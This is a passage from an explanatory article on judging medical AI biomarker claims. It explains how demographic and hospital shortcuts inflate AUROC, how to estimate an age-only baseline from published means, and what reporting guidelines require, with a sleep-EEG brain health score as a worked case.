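Networks with a higher AUROC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUROC elsewhere, but a small gap between groups in Boston did not reliably mean a small gap elsewhere. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and trait, networks with smaller gaps in Boston tended to have larger ones at the other sites. Separately, a network trained on CheXpert wrongly cleared ill men and women at nearly the same rate, but on the Boston images that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. Developers can miss such a change if they check only the overall AUROC in external tests, so they should also report error rates by age and sex at each site.

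Networks chosen for encoding the least demographic information treated groups more evenly at new hospitals than networks chosen for having the smallest gap between groups in Boston. Yang and colleagues suggest, however, that a model's reliance on a trait should match the trait's causal effect, so they do not recommend removing every trait from every model. Sex, for example, directly affects the risk of breast cancer.

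### Brain scans

In *Invisible Attributes, Visible Biases*, Achara, Puyol Anton and colleagues at King's College London (2025) trained networks to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people using brain MRI, where clinicians cannot reliably see a person's sex or race. In their biased training sets, most of the patients came from one sex and most of the healthy people from the other. The test set had the opposite pattern. The proportion of patients was the same as in an unbiased comparison set, so a change in how common the disease was could not explain the result.

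Performance fell clearly when the team biased the data by sex, and less when it biased the data by race. The team had scans from only 85 Black participants and could not make the racial imbalance as extreme, so the smaller drop does not show that networks rely less on race.

Later that year, the group repeated the experiment on sex with a balanced test set in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025). The biased training set contained 174 women and 4 men who were healthy, and 2 women and 140 men with Alzheimer's disease. The network trained on it did worse on its weakest combination of sex and diagnosis than a network trained on more balanced data did on its own. As in Google's X-ray experiments, the two networks encoded sex about equally well. A probe predicted sex with an AUROC of 0.79 from the biased network's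 features and 0.76 from the other's.

Both experiments show that networks can learn a demographic shortcut from brain scans if the training data contain one, but not that any particular published biomarker has done so. To test an existing biomarker, a reviewer has to leave the model unchanged and alter the link between age and disease only in the test data.

### When the hospital is the shortcut

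Testing at a new hospital is better at exposing shortcuts that depend on where the data came from. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied a design that was common early in the pandemic. They took X-rays of people with COVID-19 from an online collection made up largely of figures in scientific papers, and X-rays of people without it from a single American hospital. The source of an X-ray therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

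The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half their performance on X-rays from Spain. One cue they used was the marker showing which side of the body is which, because its style differed between the sources. Swapping the markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predictions more than swapping random patches of the same size.

The networks' remaining performance at the new hospitals did not necessarily come from detecting COVID-19. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could also identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam there, and that differences in how staff positioned patients were similar in both datasets. If these features predict the diagnosis in both datasets, a network can keep using them.

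### Leave-one-site-out testing

Developers with data from several hospitals can check for site shortcuts before they have access to a new hospital. In leave-one-site-out testing, they train the model on all the hospitals but one, test it on the one they left out, and repeat until every hospital has been the test site. If a model has learned to recognise a hospital's scanner and guess from that hospital's disease rate, this shortcut does not help it at a hospital left out of training.

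The method requires both patients and controls at every site. It could not have been used with the early COVID-19 data, because AUROC is calculated from patient-control pairs and a source that contains only patients has none.

A model can still use age as a shortcut in leave-one-site-out testing if patients are older than controls at every site. The testing can reveal the shortcut if the age gap varies between sites. Suppose patients are 8 years older than controls at one site, 4 years older at another and the same age at a third. The noisy copy of age would have AUROCs of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.50, falling along with those of age itself (0.76, 0.64 and 0.50). A disease sign unrelated to age would stay at 0.64. Averaging the sites would hide this pattern, so developers should report the AUROC of both the model and age for each site.

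Good results at sites left out of training do not guarantee good results at the next hospital. Nagaputra and colleagues compared three of their entries in the PhysioNet sleep contest, using the contest's age-conditioned AUROC. The comparison used 1,103 recordings from three institutions, including 84 from people who were later diagnosed. One system used only N2 sleep, a common stage of non-dreaming sleep, another combined four models, and the third used 186 measures of the whole night.

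| System | Leave-one-site-out | Hidden site |
|---|---|---|
| N2 sleep | 0.662 | 0.563 |
| Four models combined | 0.601 | 0.647 |
| 186 measures | 0.553 | 0.567 |

The first-ranked system came last at the hidden site, but with only three systems this would happen by chance one time in three. Nagaputra and colleagues interpret the reversal as a sign that model selection was unstable, not as evidence that the method fails in general. They noticed it only after seeing the hidden-site scores, and the scores of the last two systems at that site differed by only 0.004.

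The three sites also differed greatly in size, with 857, 54 and 192 recordings. When the team left out the largest, the systems trained on only 246 recordings and were tested on the other 857, which made up 78% of the combined result. For the hidden site, each system trained on all 1,103. Leave-one-site-out testing may therefore have favoured a system that learned well from little data. The system with 186 measures had a combined AUROC of 0.553, but its AUROC was 0.522 at the largest site, 0.562 at the smallest and 0.664 at the third.

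Nagaputra and colleagues chose the combined system based on its score at the hidden site, so only the contest's final test institution can provide an independent estimate of its performance.

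## Judging a published biomarker claim

Readers of a published paper rarely have the model or its scores, but they usually have an AUROC, a table describing the participants and perhaps a comparison with age and sex. These are often enough to judge whether the score predicts the diagnosis, adds to what a clinician already knows, or measures the disease itself. It makes sense to start with the participant table, which takes a minute to read, and to look later for results that few papers report.

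### The order of examination

A reader should first look for the mean age and standard deviation of patients and controls. These figures should describe the people in the test set and count each person once, because averaging over recordings hid an eight-year gap in the Swedish COPD data. If a paper gives ages only for the whole sample, readers can't tell how much of the AUROC comes from age, and the result shows only that the score predicts the diagnosis. Similar ages in both groups make age an unlikely explanation, but the reader still has to compare sex, hospital and equipment.

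The next thing to check is the AUROC that age and sex alone achieve in the same test patients. If it is as high as the model's, the model's accuracy isn't evidence that it found a sign of disease. If it is close to 0.5, either the two groups are similar in age and sex or the team fitted the baseline badly, and the reported ages usually show which. The ages can also show that a baseline well above 0.5 is still too weak, as in the voice-and-video test for Alzheimer's disease.

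A model that predicts the diagnosis worse than age does may still add information to age. To see whether it does, the reader can check for a regression that includes age, sex and the model's score, with a test of the score's coefficient. Without that regression, a paper whose biomarker predicts worse than age has not shown that the biomarker adds anything. A non-significant coefficient in a small study is only weak evidence that the biomarker adds nothing, as is a non-significant DeLong's test comparing regressions with and without the score.

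The joint model can mislead if it uses the wrong curve for age, so same-age performance matters too. In a study with at least 100 patients, an AUROC near 0.5 among people of the same age means the model detects little besides age. If a paper omits this figure but reports results by age group, the reader can use those instead, though they are less convincing when the groups span 15 or 20 years.

The score's correlation with age in healthy people helps explain a large difference between the ordinary and same-age AUROCs. If the correlation is strong, a same-age AUROC near chance suggests that the score is just a noisy estimate of age, while a high one suggests that the score combines age with a sign of disease. A paper can omit this correlation with little harm if it reports the same-age AUROC.

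Finally, the reader should check where the team tested the model. If the team used only one hospital, the model may have learned to recognise a scanner or a ward rather than the disease. Results from several hospitals should come with the ages and the demographic baseline for each site, because a model that relies on age can still perform well at a second hospital with the same age gap between patients and controls.

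### Estimating the age-only AUROC from printed means

When a paper prints ages but no baseline, a reader can estimate one. If patients have mean age m₁ and standard deviation s₁, controls have m₀ and s₀, and age is roughly normally distributed in both groups, then

age-only AUROC = Φ((m₁ − m₀) / √(s₁² + s₀²)).

Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derived the AUROC of a single variable under this assumption and checked their results with simulations.

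A table in Ganglberger, Sun and colleagues' *Brain Health from Sleep EEG*, published in February 2026, provides an example. It lists 387 people with dementia, with a mean age of 71 and a standard deviation of 10, and 1,923 people with memory symptoms, with a mean of 65 and a standard deviation of 9. The paper does not compare these groups with each other, but a memory clinic might want to. Age alone would have an AUROC of

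Φ(6 / √(10² + 9²)) = Φ(0.446) = 0.67.

A sleep score that separated these two groups with an AUROC of 0.67 would therefore do no better than their dates of birth.

The table also gives the range containing the middle 95% of ages, so readers can check the assumption that ages are normally distributed. For dementia, the range is 52 to 87. A normal distribution would give about 51 to 91, which is close enough for a rough estimate.

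A few details can spoil the calculation:

- Some papers print the standard error of the mean instead of the standard deviation. For the 387 people with dementia, it would be 10/√387, or about 0.5 years. Using standard errors in the formula would give an AUROC of almost exactly 1.
- If a paper gives a median and quartiles, the distance between the quartiles divided by 1.35 approximates the standard deviation, provided that the ages are not badly skewed.
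- If patients are younger than controls, the formula gives a figure below 0.5. Subtracting it from 1 gives the AUROC of a baseline that ranks younger people higher.
- The formula leaves out sex. The AUROC of sex alone is 0.5 plus half the difference in the proportion of men (or women). In the example, 41% of the dementia group and 46% of the comparison group are women, which gives only 0.525.

### A brain health score from sleep

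Ganglberger and colleagues trained a network on 36,520 overnight recordings from 27,359 people. The network converts one EEG channel from each night into 1,024 numbers and uses them to predict cognitive test results, diseases and ordinary sleep measurements. They then combined the 1,024 numbers into a single brain health score, choosing the weights so that a higher score goes with better cognition and less disease.

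The abstract reports AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75 for classifying disease, compared with 0.50 to 0.55 for the baseline. These figures are for the full network, which has a separate output for each disease, not for the single score.

The baseline used only age and sex, and the study's design made it weak. For each disease, the team chose controls whose joint distribution of age and sex was similar to the patients', so neither trait could predict much. In an ordinary clinic, age would predict dementia far better than the baseline's 0.55. The comparison therefore shows that the network predicts dementia better than age does in this sample, but not that it would do so in general.

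The main table gives the patients' ages but not the controls'. The patients' mean ages range from 46 for bipolar disorder to 84 for dementia in a study of older women. The team compared patients' and controls' ages with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which can detect any kind of difference between two distributions. With only 33 women in the dementia group, the test could easily miss an age gap of a year or two, so the baseline's AUROC is better evidence that the matching worked.

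That evidence is slightly inconsistent, because the abstract puts the baseline at 0.50 to 0.55 while the results section gives 0.50 to 0.62 across nine diseases. If age alone accounted for the 0.62, the average ages of patients and controls would differ by 0.43 standard deviations, or a little over four years if their ages varied as much as the dementia patients' did.

Even this would not explain the network's results. *Heterogeneity in coronary heart disease risk* offers a way to check, by using the formula AUROC = Φ(σ/√2) to convert published AUROCs with and without an imaging marker into a spread of risk, σ. The marker adds the difference between the two values of σ². A baseline AUROC of 0.62 gives a σ² of 0.19. The network's lowest and highest AUROCs in the results section, 0.66 and 0.75, give 0.34 and 0.91. Subtracting the baseline's σ² from each and converting back to AUROC would still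 leave the EEG with an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.73 of its own.

Because the network also receives age and sex as inputs, the study compares age and sex alone with age, sex and EEG together, which is the right way to measure what EEG adds. But matching has removed most of what age could contribute, so the size of the gain does not apply to a clinic.

When the team compared people within ten-year age groups, those with dementia or mild cognitive impairment had lower brain health scores than those without a documented disease. The score's correlation with age was −0.32 across all participants, which is too weak for the score to be mostly a copy of age. If a score with that correlation were related to diagnosis only through age, its AUROC would be only 0.59 in a study whose patients were one standard deviation older than the controls. The paper's main results do not include the correlation for healthy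 people separately, but the team has published the scores for cohorts whose data it can share, so researchers with access to the ages and diagnoses could calculate it.

The disease results come from five-fold cross-validation, with all of each person's recordings in the same fold. Most of the patients attended Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston, and the team did not test disease classification at a hospital outside the training data, so the network may still be using shortcuts other than age. The patients already had their diagnoses when they slept in the laboratory, so many were probably taking drugs for them, and many antidepressants reduce REM sleep. The network also recognised heart attacks and high blood pressure with AUROCs in the same range as those for brain diseases, so it may partly be detecting poor general health or broken sleep.

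Matching also affects how useful the test looks. At a cut-off that correctly classifies 75% of controls as negative, the network detects about 55% of patients with depression, mild cognitive impairment or dementia. With roughly as many patients as controls, about 70% of its positive results are correct. If 5% of the people tested had the disease, only about 10% would be correct.

### Cognition and mortality without matching

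The team did not match participants for the cognitive tests, where age and sex were a much stronger baseline. Predictions from age and sex alone had a correlation with fluid cognition scores of 0.61 among patients at Massachusetts General and 0.46 in a Korean study. The network raised the correlation by only about 0.01 to 0.12 across five cohorts. It improved more on crystallized cognition, which covers accumulated knowledge such as vocabulary, with gains of 0.09 to 0.22 in three cohorts but none in two others. The baseline leaves out education, which predicts such knowledge well.

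The mortality analysis tests the single brain health score using Cox regression, which relates the death rate to several variables at once, here age and the score. A hazard ratio of 0.69 means that, among people of the same age, the death rate is 31% lower for each standard deviation higher the score is.

| Cohort | People | Died | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Osteoporotic Fractures in Men study | 2,454 | 78% | 0.69 |
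| Framingham Heart Study | 744 | 10% | 0.85 (not significant) |
| Massachusetts General Hospital | 8,285 | 4% | 0.65 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center | 6,483 | 11% | 0.76 |

The abstract gives only 0.65 and 0.69, both from cohorts that also supplied training data. The 0.76 from Beth Israel Deaconess, another Boston hospital, is a better estimate of how the score would perform elsewhere, because the network wasn't trained on that hospital's patients.

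At Beth Israel Deaconess, the C-index, a version of AUROC for the time until an event, was 0.622 for age alone and 0.646 for age plus the score. By the same conversion as before, the score would have an AUROC of roughly 0.58 among people of the same age. The team also reports a 30% net reclassification improvement (NRI), which is not much more than the continuous NRI of about 0.23 that such a weak signal would produce. In the Massachusetts General cohort, most of the C-index of 0.81 came from age, since adding the score to age raised it by only about 0.02.

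The regressions adjusted for age, so the score probably does not predict death merely by estimating age. Sex cannot explain the result in the men's study. But the regressions did not adjust for existing illness, and people with heart failure, for example, tend to sleep badly and die sooner.

The team also compared the score with a brain-age index calculated from sleep EEG. At Beth Israel Deaconess, adding the brain health score to age and the index improved the regression (p < 0.0001), while adding the index to age and the score did not (p = 0.42). Training on cognition and disease seems to have worked better for predicting death than training on age.

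The claim that the network predicts existing diagnoses therefore still holds, at least for patients like those it trained on. The claim that sleep EEG adds predictive information to age and sex also holds. The addition is small for mortality, and matched data can't show how large it would be for diagnosis in a clinic. The claim that the score measures brain health needs other evidence, such as a link between the score and changes that pathologists find in the brain after death.

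### What the guidelines ask for

Three recent guidelines cover studies of this kind. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists what authors should report about a prediction model. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides questions for judging a model's quality and the risk of bias in its results. *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) covers diagnostic tests, and its 40 items appear in *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*.

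| Guideline | Participants | Predictors | Comparators |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | Eligibility, treatments and characteristics, overall and for each data source | How the team chose, defined and measured them | Measures used to compare models, "if relevant" |
| PROBAST+AI | Whether the data sources, design and selection of people were suitable | Whether the team measured them alike in everyone, without knowing the outcome, and whether they are available when doctors would use the model | The assessor names a comparator model when defining the review question |
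| STARD-AI | Eligibility, recruitment and the demographics of each dataset | How the test works and how the team developed it | Methods for "estimating or comparing" accuracy |

None of the three checklists requires a demographic baseline, and Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to evaluate a model. A paper can follow the items on participants without giving readers enough to estimate a baseline, because TRIPOD+AI and STARD-AI ask for demographics by dataset, not separately for patients and controls. *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025) describes a tool for scoring how completely papers follow the checklist, but a paper could score perfectly on the participant items and still leave the effect of age unknown.

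A model that outputs only a noisy copy of age could also do well on PROBAST+AI. Moons and colleagues define bias as a systematic error in the estimate of a model's performance. If a study of representative patients finds that this model has an AUROC of 0.71, that estimate may be accurate. It would be a mistake to conclude that the model detects disease, but the tool's questions about the analysis do not cover that conclusion.

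Reviewers can still use the guidelines to ask for the missing results. A reviewer applying PROBAST+AI can name a model based on age and sex as the comparator at the start. Under TRIPOD+AI, studies should report performance in key subgroups, so a reviewer can request the AUROC within narrow age groups.

### The results to print

Each AUROC in the table needs a confidence interval and the number of patients and controls used to calculate it. The last column gives the values for the earlier worked example, in which the biomarker responds to a sign of disease unrelated to age and the baseline uses only age.

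| Result | Why readers need it | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age, standard deviation and sex of patients and of controls, counting each person once | To see whether age or sex could explain the accuracy | Ages 72 (8) and 64 (8) |
| AUROC of age and sex | To know what a doctor could predict without the test | 0.76 |
| AUROC of the biomarker | To see whether it predicts the diagnosis | 0.64 |
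| AUROC of age, sex and biomarker together, with a test of the biomarker's coefficient | To measure incremental value | 0.785, a gain of 0.025 |
| AUROC among people within two years of each other in age | To find out whether any signal remains beyond age | 0.64 |
| Correlation between score and age in disease-free people | To see how strongly the score follows age | 0 |
| All of these results for each test site | To check whether performance depends on the local age gap | With no age gap: age 0.50, biomarker 0.64 |
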